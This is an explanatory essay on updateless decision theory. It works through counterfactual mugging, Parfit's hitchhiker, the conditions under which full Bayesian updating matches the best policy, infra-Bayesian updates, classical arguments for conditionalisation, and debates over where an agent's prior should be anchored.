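# Justifying full updating in updateless decision theory

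## What updateless decision theory does with an observation

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent following it uses the probabilities it had before making an observation to work out which overall plan promises the best result, then does its part in that plan whatever it observes. Under most theories of choice, the agent first updates its probabilities on the observation and then picks the best action. Both procedures usually lead to the same action, but when they don't, an agent following UDT may knowingly take a loss for the sake of a possibility that its own evidence has ruled out. A further question is whether UDT also lets an agent disregard such possibilities and simply make the best of the situation it is in.

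Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before accounting for a given observation. An agent conditions on an observation by dropping the cases that the observation rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest proportionally so that they sum to one. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time. The prior probability that the second ball is red is 1/2. If the agent sees that the first ball is red and conditions on that observation, the probability becomes 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

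A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it" is a single policy, though it contains two actions. A decision tree is a diagram of chance events, choices and payoffs, where each path is one way things could go. Conditioning on an observation removes the branches inconsistent with it, but a policy covers the whole tree, including branches the agent will never reach.

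UDT tells the agent to carry out the policy π with the highest expected utility by its prior:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h)

Here h runs over all the paths through the tree, P(h | π) is the prior probability of a path if the agent follows π, and U(h) is the utility at the end of that path. In *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) explains that the algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it uses any input, and stores the best one. When an input arrives, the algorithm looks up the matching output, so the observation determines which part of the plan the agent carries out but does not change the plan.

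The theory came out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posed the puzzle that is still its standard illustration. That August Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described a decision procedure for an artificial agent that handles the puzzle without an explicit conditioning step; the name "updateless" came later. The *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, traces Dai's idea to a 2006 email. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit the philosopher David Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in 1994, and mention a procedure similar to Dai's that another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed in 2010.

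Dai's first version differed from the formula above in one respect. It used the prior to rank single actions, without also choosing the agent's responses to other observations. In February 2010 Dai replaced it with UDT 1.1, which ranks whole policies. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of why the change matters. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that it would take $10 on the other face, and treats that response as independent of its present one. Taking $10 then has an expected value of $9 and taking $20 only $2, so the agent takes $10. An agent that compares policies sees that "take $20 on either face" yields $20 for certain. From here on, UDT means UDT 1.1.

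Causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common rivals, disagree about how to evaluate an option. An evidential theorist asks how good the outcome will probably be if the agent takes an action, and treats the action as evidence about anything correlated with it. A causal theorist counts only what the action would bring about. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives the value of an act A as Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the disagreement with two identical programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, a causal reasoner values cooperating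 at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects for every p. An evidential reasoner notes that the two moves must match, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is separate from the dispute over whether to evaluate actions or policies. In their usual formulations, both theories condition on what the agent has observed and then evaluate actions, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can build a causal theory that ranks policies instead. Dai's theory is closer to evidential decision theory. It also has the agent treat its choice as determining the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

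### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's puzzle, Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, when Omega explains it and says that the coin landed tails. Should the agent pay?

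The tree begins with the toss. The tails branch leads to a choice between paying and refusing, and ends at −$100 or $0. On heads the agent has nothing to choose. That branch ends at $10,000 or $0, depending on Omega's prediction of the choice on the other branch. If utility equals money and Omega never errs, the two available policies compare like this:

| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected value by the prior | Value after conditioning on tails |
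|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, the policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 10,000 = 4,950, compared with 0 for refusing, so UDT recommends paying. An agent that conditions on tails assigns heads a probability of zero, so it compares −100 with 0 and refuses to pay.

Omega's predictions can be far from perfect without changing the result. Under the prior, the coin is equally likely to land either way. If it lands one way, paying costs the agent $100. If it lands the other way, the agent gains $10,000 whenever its disposition to pay changes Omega's prediction. Paying is therefore the better policy as long as Omega is more likely to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser by more than one percentage point. Dai modelled the case as a short computer program, with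 the faces of the coin swapped, and required only that paying raise the chance of the favourable prediction by a large enough margin.

An agent can thus approve of paying before the toss and refuse after it, though its preferences haven't changed. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent would commit in advance to an action that it will not choose when the time comes. The wiki entry works out when each kind of agent changes its mind, assuming the agent gives no probability to being a simulation inside Omega's prediction. Before Omega examines the agent to predict its choice, causal and evidential agents would both commit to paying. After the examination, but before the agent learns how the coin fell, the causal agent refuses because nothing it does now can alter what Omega has recorded. The evidential agent still agrees to pay if it regards its choice as correlated with Omega's model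 of it, but it refuses once it learns that the coin fell tails.

Nesov designed the puzzle to rule out the easy reasons for paying. An agent that knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. On tails it would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so even an agent that conditions on everything it observes would pay. But the agent in the puzzle learns of the game too late to sign a contract. The offer will never recur, so the agent has no reason to pay for the sake of its reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent can't justify paying by pointing to counterparts in other worlds who collect the $10,000.

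With these ways of avoiding the problem ruled out, the case against paying is simple. One reader of Nesov's post argued almost at once that the even odds no longer apply, because Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has already lost. Another reader argued that anyone with reason to want to be the sort of person who pays when asked should pay when asked. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about which probabilities should govern the choice. Nesov left open whether an agent that pays for a merely counterfactual benefit is really "winning".

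### What counts as a full update

The agent that refuses Omega has made a full update. Given an observation o, a full update has two parts. The agent replaces its prior by the probabilities conditional on o, and it then chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a | o) = Σ P(h | o, a) × U(h)

where the sum now takes in only the paths on which o occurs. (A causal theorist would read the a in this formula as an intervention that sets the action, rather than as one more piece of evidence.) Both parts matter. A follower of UDT who hands over the $100 need not be in any doubt about the coin, and would happily bet at long odds that it landed tails. What such an agent declines to do is let the tails branch alone decide how it answers Omega.

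It is easy to mistake this for a refusal to react to evidence at all. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's puzzle took the essence of UDT to be a policy that the agent sets now and never updates, and another had to explain that nothing in the theory stops an agent from doing different things in different circumstances. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and hardly any good policy is constant. Dai's post contains a neat demonstration with the urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent must state a probability q that the next ball is red. It scores log q if the ball is red and log(1 − q) if it is white, and it wants the highest expected total. Consider the entry in its policy for the case in which one red ball has come out so far. That case has a prior probability of 1/2, so the entry contributes

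1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the expected total. The contribution is largest at q = 4/9, and the factor of 1/2 in front makes no difference to where the maximum lies. The same reasoning gives 3/8 after two reds, and so on down the urn. These are exactly the figures that conditioning would give, and the agent arrives at them by ranking policies from the prior. In this problem an observer could not tell from the agent's answers whether it had made a full update or had followed UDT.

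Updating on some of one's information is also different from updating on all of it. The figure of $4,950 depends on assuming that Omega exists, keeps its word and is running this particular game. An agent that takes those facts as given but ignores how the coin landed has partially updated, and how much it takes as given can determine what it does. For example, in a variant from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent opens a box. With probability p, a rival predictor steps out and pays the agent $10,000 if it would have refused Omega. Otherwise, Omega steps out and plays the usual game. Suppose p is 1/2, and the agent is facing Omega after the coin has landed tails.

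- If it conditions on nothing, paying is worth 1/2 × 4,950 = 2,475 and refusing is worth 1/2 × 10,000 = 5,000, so it refuses.
- If it conditions on Omega's appearance but leaves the coin open, the comparison is 4,950 against 0, and it pays.
- If it conditions on the coin as well, the comparison is −100 against 0, and it refuses again.

Only the last of these agents has fully updated. The agent that conditions on nothing takes the same action for a different reason, and would switch to paying if p fell below about 0.33. An agent's action alone therefore doesn't show how much it has updated, and "the prior" in the definition of UDT is ambiguous unless the definition specifies what information it already contains.

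Under a given prior, a policy of full updating can never do better than the policy that UDT selects. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent that chooses among policies can always act as if it conditioned on everything it sees, because that is one of the available policies, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. They add that conditioning usually is the best policy. A reader replying to Nesov gave an everyday example. Two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000, and while you are out your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf for $100. It loses, and Bob asks for his money back. The odds and sums match Omega's, but another reader doubted that the outcomes were linked in the same way. If Bob would have handed over the winnings whether or not you are someone who repays him for a losing ticket, then a policy of repaying costs you $50 in expectation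 and earns nothing. Leaving friendship and future favours aside, UDT then recommends not repaying Bob, as would updating on the losing ticket.

UDT therefore recommends full updating in some cases, such as Bob's ticket and the urn, and rejects it in others, such as Omega's coin as Nesov tells the story. Someone who wants to keep the $100 might still dispute the last result within UDT, by arguing that the correct prior already includes the fact that the coin fell tails, or that the tree should start at Omega's request instead of at the toss. This raises the question of when UDT itself recommends a full update.

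## When conditioning and the best policy agree

To see when UDT recommends a full update, it helps to write a policy's value by the prior in terms of its value after the observation. Take a single observation o and divide a policy into two parts. Let a stand for what the agent does once it has seen o, and σ for everything the policy prescribes in other circumstances. Each path through the tree either contains o or doesn't, so the expected utility of the policy is

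EU(a, σ) = P(o) × E[U | o] + P(not o) × E[U | not o]

where E[U | o] is the expected utility over the paths that contain o. In general, everything on the right can depend on both parts of the policy. A full update looks for the response that makes E[U | o] largest. It ignores the probability in front of that quantity and the whole of the second term.

Suppose, though, that switching from a to another response a′ changes neither P(o) nor the second term. The second term then cancels when the agent compares the two policies:

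EU(a, σ) − EU(a′, σ) = P(o) × (E[U | o, a] − E[U | o, a′])

As long as P(o) is positive, the left side has the same sign as the bracket on the right. The response that looks better after the observation is therefore part of the better policy, and a UDT agent can safely make a full update. If P(o) is zero, the first term is zero whatever the agent would do after o. All responses to o are then equally good under the prior, and the conditional probabilities needed for a full update are undefined.

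P(o) can "depend" on what an agent does after seeing o, even though that action normally can't cause o, which has already happened. Somebody may have predicted the response and acted on the prediction, so that agents with different responses see o with different probabilities. UDT counts this as dependence because it compares policies, and the prediction varies with the policy. On a purely causal reading, neither P(o) nor the second term would vary with a later action, and the condition would look much easier to meet than it is.

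The condition also concerns one observation at a time, with the rest of the policy held constant. If an agent is to update fully on every observation and still end up with the best policy overall, no response may alter the probability of any observation, or the expected utility after any observation except its own. The value of a policy is then a sum of separate terms, one for each observation, and the agent can maximise each term separately. Dai's offer of $10 or $20 doesn't meet this requirement, because the payment when the coin lands on one face depends on what the agent would have chosen if it had landed on the other.

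### A weather forecast

Most everyday observations meet the condition. Suppose the prior probability of rain is 0.4, and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 2 and getting wet lowers it by 10. The agent hears a forecast of rain with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a forecast of dry weather with probability 0.56.

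An agent that conditions on a forecast of rain raises its probability of rain to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is then 7.27, which is more than the loss of 2 from carrying it, so the agent takes it. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is then only 1.43, so the agent leaves it behind.

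An agent that follows UDT compares all four policies from the prior:

| Policy | Contribution from rain forecasts | Contribution from dry forecasts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −0.88 | −1.12 | −2.00 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | −0.88 | −0.80 | −1.68 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | −3.20 | −1.12 | −4.32 |
| Never take it | −3.20 | −0.80 | −4.00 |

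Conditioning produces the best policy, which has a value of −1.68. Each of the two middle columns contains only two different figures because the response to one forecast doesn't affect the contribution from the other. Taking the umbrella after a forecast of rain is worth 3.20 − 0.88 = 2.32 more than leaving it, whatever the agent does after a dry forecast. This is the conditional advantage of 5.27 multiplied by 0.44, which matches the cancelled formula. The contributions are independent because forecasters pay no attention to what this agent will do with the forecast.

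### Observations and payoffs that depend on the response

In the puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert who can pay for a lift only after reaching town. The driver is a good judge of people and offers the lift only after predicting that the traveller will pay on arrival. AlephNeil, a contributor to LessWrong, assigned values to the outcomes to explain UDT. Staying in the desert is worth 0, and reaching town is worth 10, minus 1 if the traveller pays. Once in town, the traveller gets 10 by refusing and 9 by paying, but judged from the outset, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.

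Let o be the traveller's arrival in town. With a perfect driver, P(o) is 1 for a traveller who would pay and 0 for one who wouldn't. The second term is zero for both because the desert is worth 0, so the disagreement comes entirely from P(o). That result depends on where the utility scale starts. If the desert were worth −10, paying −1 and refusing 0, the preferences would be the same, but the second term would be 0 for the payer and −10 for the refuser. When P(o) varies with the policy, only the sum of the two terms has a meaning independent of the scale.

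The figure of 10 is also odd if the driver is perfect. No refuser ever reaches town, so the expected utility of a refuser who has arrived there is undefined. The comparison of 10 with 9 comes from assuming arrival and then imagining each action. This problem disappears if the driver is fallible. If the driver predicts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 9r and refusing is worth 10(1 − r), which gives 8.91 and 0.10 at r = 0.99. Paying is the better policy whenever r exceeds 10/19, or about 0.526, but a traveller who updates fully on being in town refuses at every value of r.

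Counterfactual mugging violates the other half of the condition. Here o is the coin landing tails, which has probability 1/2 under every policy. The second term, the value of the heads branch, varies with the policy. It is 5,000 for an agent who would pay on tails and 0 for one who would refuse, while the first term is only 50 higher for refusing.

The two puzzles often appear together as arguments for UDT, but someone could reasonably find the hitchhiker's payment sensible and the payment to Omega absurd. The hitchhiker who pays is alive in town and can see the benefit of being disposed to pay, while the agent who pays Omega benefits only in a branch that didn't happen. The decomposition doesn't settle whether that view is right, but it does identify what an agent who refuses to pay leaves out of the calculation in each puzzle.

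### How much influence it takes

The condition is sufficient for agreement, but it isn't necessary. If P(o) is the same under both responses, the difference between two policies is

P(o) × (difference in value after o) + (difference in the second term)

and a full update gives the wrong answer only if the second difference outweighs the first and points the other way. A small influence on the unobserved branch may therefore do no harm.

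Whether conditioning and the best policy agree depends on Omega's accuracy. With Nesov's sums, paying is the better policy only if Omega is over one percentage point more likely to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser. If Omega predicts either disposition correctly with probability r, that gap is 2r − 1, so r must exceed 0.505. At r = 0.503, Omega's predictions still depend slightly on the agent's disposition, and being a payer raises the value of the heads branch by 30. But it lowers the value of the tails branch by 50, so UDT refuses, as does everyone who conditions on tails. The two procedures therefore agree even though the second term depends on the response.

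The threshold is so low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. For a coin that lands tails with probability p, a payment c and a prize B, the policy of paying is best when

(1 − p) × (2r − 1) × B > p × c

With a fair coin and a prize of only $200, Omega would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for UDT to pay. With Nesov's amounts and a perfect Omega, UDT would refuse if the prior probability of tails were above about 0.990.

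The direction of the influence matters as well as its size. If Omega instead gives the $10,000 on heads to agents it expects to refuse on tails, the agent's response has a large effect on the unobserved branch, but the full update is still safe because both terms favour refusing. Despite these exceptions, the original condition is useful because an agent can often check it from the structure of the problem alone, while the exact comparison requires the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

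### An update that keeps both terms

An agent could also update without throwing anything away. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian framework, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can't describe their surroundings with a single precise set of probabilities, contains a rule that does this. A hypothesis in the framework is a set of environments. Each environment gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in response to its actions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, and it values a policy by the lowest expected utility that any of them would give. (It can still have an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses.)

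Suppose the agent observes a history h. The rule turns each environment e into three items:

- the environment as it will behave from now on, which is e conditional on h
- a weight λ = P(h), the probability of reaching this situation in the first place
- an offset b = P(not h) × E[U | not h], the value that comes from not reaching it

From then on the agent values a way of continuing by the lowest result, across the set, of

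λ × E[U | h] + b

This is the decomposition at the start of the section, so the agent ranks its ways of continuing as it would have in advance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the value of the unobserved branch as moving into the offset instead of disappearing. To work out λ and b, the agent must know what it would have done had h not occurred, but not what it is about to do. The full rule also shifts and rescales the numbers into a standard form, which leaves their order unchanged. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy's framework is new mainly in joining such rules to a theory of learning.

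If the set contains a single environment of this kind, λ and b are the same for every way of continuing. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each can't change which is highest, so the agent can drop both and condition in the ordinary way. A full update is thus the infra-Bayesian update with constant λ and b. The same special case appears in the 2026 paper, where the update reduces to Bayes' rule when each hypothesis has just one "minimal point" (one candidate for the worst case) and ordinary probabilities represent all the remaining uncertainty.

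With more than one environment, the offset can determine the agent's choice. Environments in this setting react to the agent's actions but not to what it would do elsewhere, so two environments represent Omega's prediction, one where it predicted payment and one where it predicted refusal. In both, the agent gets an enormous utility N if it proves the prediction wrong. An agent that looks at the worst case therefore ignores wrong predictions, because N makes their utility too high to be the worst case. When the coin lands tails, λ is 1/2 in both environments, while b is 5,000 where Omega predicted payment and 0 where it predicted refusal.

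| Choice on tails | Value if Omega predicted payment | Value if Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, keeping λ and b | 4,950 | N/2 | 4,950 |
| Refuse, keeping λ and b | N/2 + 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, dropping λ and b | −100 | N | −100 |
| Refuse, dropping λ and b | N | 0 | 0 |

The agent that keeps both quantities pays, and the one that drops them refuses. The agent that pays has still updated, in the sense that it plans only for the tails branch from now on. It represents the heads branch as a single number for each environment.

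The hitchhiker is harder to fit into this form. If a perfect driver predicts refusal, the traveller stays in the desert and cannot prove the driver wrong. That environment yields 0 under either policy, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer paying. The framework can avoid this by specifying the probability of each outcome directly for each policy, instead of building an environment that responds only to actions. For a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time, updating on the arrival then gives λ = 0.99 for a payer and 0.01 for a refuser. The offset is 0 for both, and the values are 8.91 and 0.10, the same as before the journey.

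### The classical case for conditionalising

Philosophers and economists have long argued that a rational agent should plan to conditionalise, which means replacing its prior with the conditional probabilities. The main argument for this evaluates plans from the prior, as UDT does, although UDT can disagree with the conclusion.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, sets out a version that goes back to Leonard Savage, I. J. Good and Peter Brown. An agent has prior probabilities c(w) over possible worlds w. It will learn exactly one of the propositions E₁ to Eₙ, and it has a rule that supplies new probabilities for each case. It then faces a decision and picks the option with the highest expected utility by its new probabilities. If Aᵢ is the option it would choose after learning Eᵢ, the prior value of the rule is

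Σ c(Eᵢ) × [Σ c(w | Eᵢ) × u(Aᵢ, w)]

where the outer sum runs over the propositions it might learn. The expression in square brackets is as large as possible when the agent chooses by the conditional probabilities c(w | Eᵢ). No rule that gives one definite answer to each piece of evidence can therefore beat conditionalising, and any rule that departs from it does worse in some decision problem.

According to Pettigrew, this assumes that the agent learns its evidence with certainty, that the possible pieces of evidence are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and that the agent had a prior opinion about each one. The standard proof also requires the rule to give a single answer. The formula implicitly assumes that the prior c(w) is the same whichever rule the agent adopts, and that an option's utility depends only on the option and the world. Together, these last two assumptions guarantee that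 the agent's response to Eᵢ can't affect the probability of Eᵢ or the payoff in the other cases.

Counterfactual mugging violates one of these assumptions however one describes the worlds. If the worlds are just "heads" and "tails", the payoff in the heads world depends on the option the agent would choose in the tails world. If each world also specifies Omega's prediction, the payoff again depends only on the option and the world, but the probabilities of the worlds now depend on the agent's rule. The probability that the hitchhiker reaches town also depends on the agent's rule. The theorem is correct but doesn't cover these cases. Its standard is that the best plan is the one with the highest expected utility by the prior. An agent that accepts this standard has reason both to conditionalise on the forecast and to pay Omega.

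The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a similar theorem that uses a score for the accuracy of the agent's probabilities in place of a decision. The urn of red and white balls is an example, and it too requires that the agent's answers don't affect the draws.

The "Dutch strategy" argument shows that an agent with a definite rule other than conditionalising will accept some pair of bets, one before the evidence and one after, that does worse in every case than another pair it could have chosen. Pettigrew shows that this argument proves less than the argument from expected utility. Suppose a meteorologist knows that a hurricane has struck one of four towns, and gives 60 per cent to Panama City, 20 to Pensacola, 15 to Mobile and 5 to Biloxi. If she learns that it struck Florida, where the first two towns are, she should conditionalise to 75 and 25. Suppose her rule instead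 allows either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, and allows the same two splits between Mobile and Biloxi if the hurricane missed Florida. Her prior is a weighted average of these permitted answers, which is enough to protect her from such bets. The argument from expected utility still counts against her rule, provided that one scores the rule by the average result of the answers it allows.

All of these arguments apply directly only to plans or dispositions. To conclude what someone should do after receiving the evidence, one usually adds the premise that a rational agent carries out the plan it made. Pettigrew points out that philosophers dispute this premise, and that he has rejected it himself. The premise matters little in the forecast case, because an agent that decides afresh after hearing the forecast chooses the same action. But the argument for paying Omega depends on it, since a critic of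 UDT can agree that paying was the best plan and deny that this is any reason to pay now.

Economists usually approach the subject through dynamic consistency. Epstein (2005), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, summarises the standard result. Suppose an agent's preferences at every point in a tree fit expected utility theory and don't depend on unrealised parts of the tree. Then its preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when it keeps the same utility function throughout and updates its prior by Bayes' rule. When a UDT agent pays Omega, it violates the assumption that preferences don't depend on unrealised parts of the tree.

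Expected utility matters to the result too. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, explains that expected utility lets an agent forget about events that didn't happen because it treats separate events separately. His example shows what happens otherwise. An agent has reached one of two equally likely situations, and must choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would have faced the same choice in the other situation. The agent's preferences give extra weight to certainty, and Wakker calculates the value of each complete plan:

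| Choice now | Would have gambled in the other situation | Would have taken $40 in the other situation |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Take $40 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The better choice now depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, even though there is no predictor. Taking $40 in both situations is especially attractive because it makes the $40 certain from the beginning. Wakker argues that an agent who sticks to its prior preferences should evaluate each present option together with the choice in the other situation that best complements it, which here means taking the $40. UDT as defined here uses expected utility, so this complication doesn't arise. UDT considers unrealised branches because of cases like Omega's, in which the payoffs depend on the policy.

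The formal definition of dynamic consistency also assumes that a choice made after an event affects payoffs only if that event occurs. *Inertial Updating* (2023) uses the common notation fEh for a plan that yields the outcomes of f if the event E occurs and the outcomes of h if it doesn't. The axiom relates preferences after E to a comparison of fEh with gEh, two plans that differ only in what happens if E occurs. Given expected utility and indifference to unrealised outcomes, it requires Bayesian updating on every event with positive prior probability and leaves beliefs after other events unrestricted. But Omega never offers a choice between two such plans, because the agent can't replace paying with refusing on tails and leave the outcome on heads as it was. An agent that refuses Omega therefore satisfies the axiom, even though before the toss it would gladly have committed itself to paying.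 Dynamic consistency in the everyday sense, of never wanting to bind one's later self, is a stronger requirement in such cases.

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) describes a way to make an agent consistent by construction. The agent treats each decision it reaches as the start of a new tree that contains only what can still follow, and chooses afresh there. Its earlier intentions don't determine what it does, so they can't conflict with it. Such an agent follows the policy that was best by the prior in the umbrella case, but refuses Omega's request unless the new tree somehow retains the influence of its choice on the prediction.

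## Anchoring the prior

An agent's beliefs change as it makes observations, and UDT's formula allows any of these successive sets of beliefs to serve as the prior. The agent's anchor is the state of information whose probabilities it uses to judge policies. If the anchor includes an observation, the agent behaves as though it had updated fully on that observation, even if it never conditions on anything again.

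To see why, let P be the agent's beliefs before it observes o, and put the anchor just after o. The agent then ranks policies by

EU_o(π) = Σ P(h | o, π) × U(h)

Paths without o have a probability of zero and contribute nothing. What remains is E[U | o], the quantity that a full update makes as large as possible. The factor P(o) and the value of the unobserved branches, which made trouble in the previous section, have both dropped out. Relative to P, the agent has made a full update. Relative to its own anchor it is following UDT to the letter, since o was certain from the start. (For the hitchhiker with a perfect driver, an anchor in town has to take the arrival as given whatever the traveller would do.)

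In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, everything depends on the probability q that the anchor gives to heads. Paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) and refusing is worth 0, so paying is the better policy only if

q > 100/10,100 = 1/101

The agent pays if its anchor predates the toss (q = 1/2) and refuses if the anchor includes the result (q = 0). Between these cases, the agent can have strong evidence of tails in its anchor and still pay. Suppose the anchor contains a news report that the coin fell tails, from a source that is right 98 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.02, and paying is worth $102 in expectation. If the source is right 99.5 per cent of the time, paying is worth −$49.50.

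### When the choice of anchor matters

For many observations the anchor makes no difference, because the best policy already responds to them as a full update would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a variant of Nesov's puzzle that separates these observations from those where the anchor matters. Omega uses a biased coin, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. The stakes are $10 and $100, and the agent pays on tails, with heads and tails swapped here to match Nesov's version.

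In version A, Omega predicts what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. The best policy by the original prior is to estimate the bias from the demonstration and pay only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. In version B, Omega pays out on heads with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying when asked, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The best policy is now to pay regardless of what the demonstration showed, as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT treats information updatefully exactly when Omega does in its counterfactual reasoning.

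Suppose the demonstration is ten tosses and all land tails. The probability of tails on the next toss is then 11/12, just over the limit. The table gives the expected gain from paying rather than refusing after this demonstration, with the rest of the policy held constant.

| Version | Anchor before the demonstration | Anchor after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A: Omega considers only this demonstration | −$0.08 | −$0.83 |
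| B: Omega averages over all demonstrations | $7.50 | −$7.78 |

In version A, refusing is better under both anchors, and the figures differ only by the prior probability of ten tails in a row, which is 1/11. An agent can therefore update on the demonstration without special justification. In version B, the two anchors lead to different choices, so an agent that wants to update needs a reason for putting its anchor after the demonstration.

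### Anchoring once and re-anchoring

An agent can fix its anchor permanently at some point. It then treats everything it learned before that point as settled, and responds to everything it learns later by looking up the best policy. Alternatively, it can move the anchor forward with each new observation so that the anchor always matches its current beliefs, which is the same as ordinary updating.

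Suppose Omega plays the original game twice, with two separate fair coins. The agent has already seen the first coin land tails, and Omega will toss the second next week. If that coin also lands tails, the three kinds of agent behave as follows:

| Anchor | Response to the first request | Response to the second request | Value by the beliefs held before either toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both tosses | Pays | Pays | $9,900 |
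| Fixed between the tosses | Refuses | Pays | $4,950 |
| Moved after every observation | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |

The agent in the middle row has fully updated once and will not do so again. It is willing to pay for the sake of an unrealised branch if that branch was still possible at its anchor.

One compromise between the second and third rows is a condition called Eventual Learning, which Abram Demski describes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). The agent always follows UDT from an anchor in its past, but the anchor keeps moving forward without limit. Demski motivates the condition with a version of the puzzle in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An agent with a fixed anchor before the toss pays forever,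 because its calculation is the same each week. Suppose instead that in week t the agent uses the beliefs it had in week t/2. If it learned in week 10 that the coin landed tails, it pays until week 19 and stops in week 20, when its anchor reaches week 10. It would still pay on a new coin toss.

Demski argues that agents have to learn which problem they face before they can solve it, and that a fixed anchor can prevent them from acting on what they learn. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. How fast the anchor moves also matters, since, as he notes, an agent whose anchor in week t is its beliefs in week t is completely updateful, although it satisfies the letter of his conditions for learning. A reader of the essay argued that no agent can both hold to its prior perfectly and learn, because learning means eventually moving to something like a posterior.

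### Candidate anchors

Updateless theorists haven't agreed on where the anchor belongs. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth reports that he asked many of them over a week and got no settled answer. As he understands it, the strong and possibly original view is that the anchor should be as early as possible, even before the agent existed. The argument for this is that others may have examined the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. If their decision depended on how the agent would behave, then the agent's existence is an observation that depends on its policy, as the hitchhiker's arrival in town does.

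But an agent anchored before its own creation knows only what it can work out about the universe by pure reason, so it must give some weight to a vast range of worlds, any of which may influence what it does in this one. Demski illustrates the danger with Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose the anchor gives Earth and Lizard World a probability of 1/2 each. On Earth, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, refusing is the better policy, and the agent refuses Omega on Earth even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent that anchors after learning that it is on Earth, but before the coin toss, pays Omega.

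The next candidate is the agent's creation, or a time shortly afterwards when it knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth finds this more sensible but asks why the agent shouldn't just commit itself then. He answers that it can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have wanted. But a reasoner with limited computing power also starts out uncertain about mathematics, as well as about the world, and its anchor may include those early mathematical opinions. Wyeth warns that it might then follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Demski and colleagues see the same problem in logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. The method allows early beliefs to be almost anything, so policies chosen from them would be more or less arbitrary.

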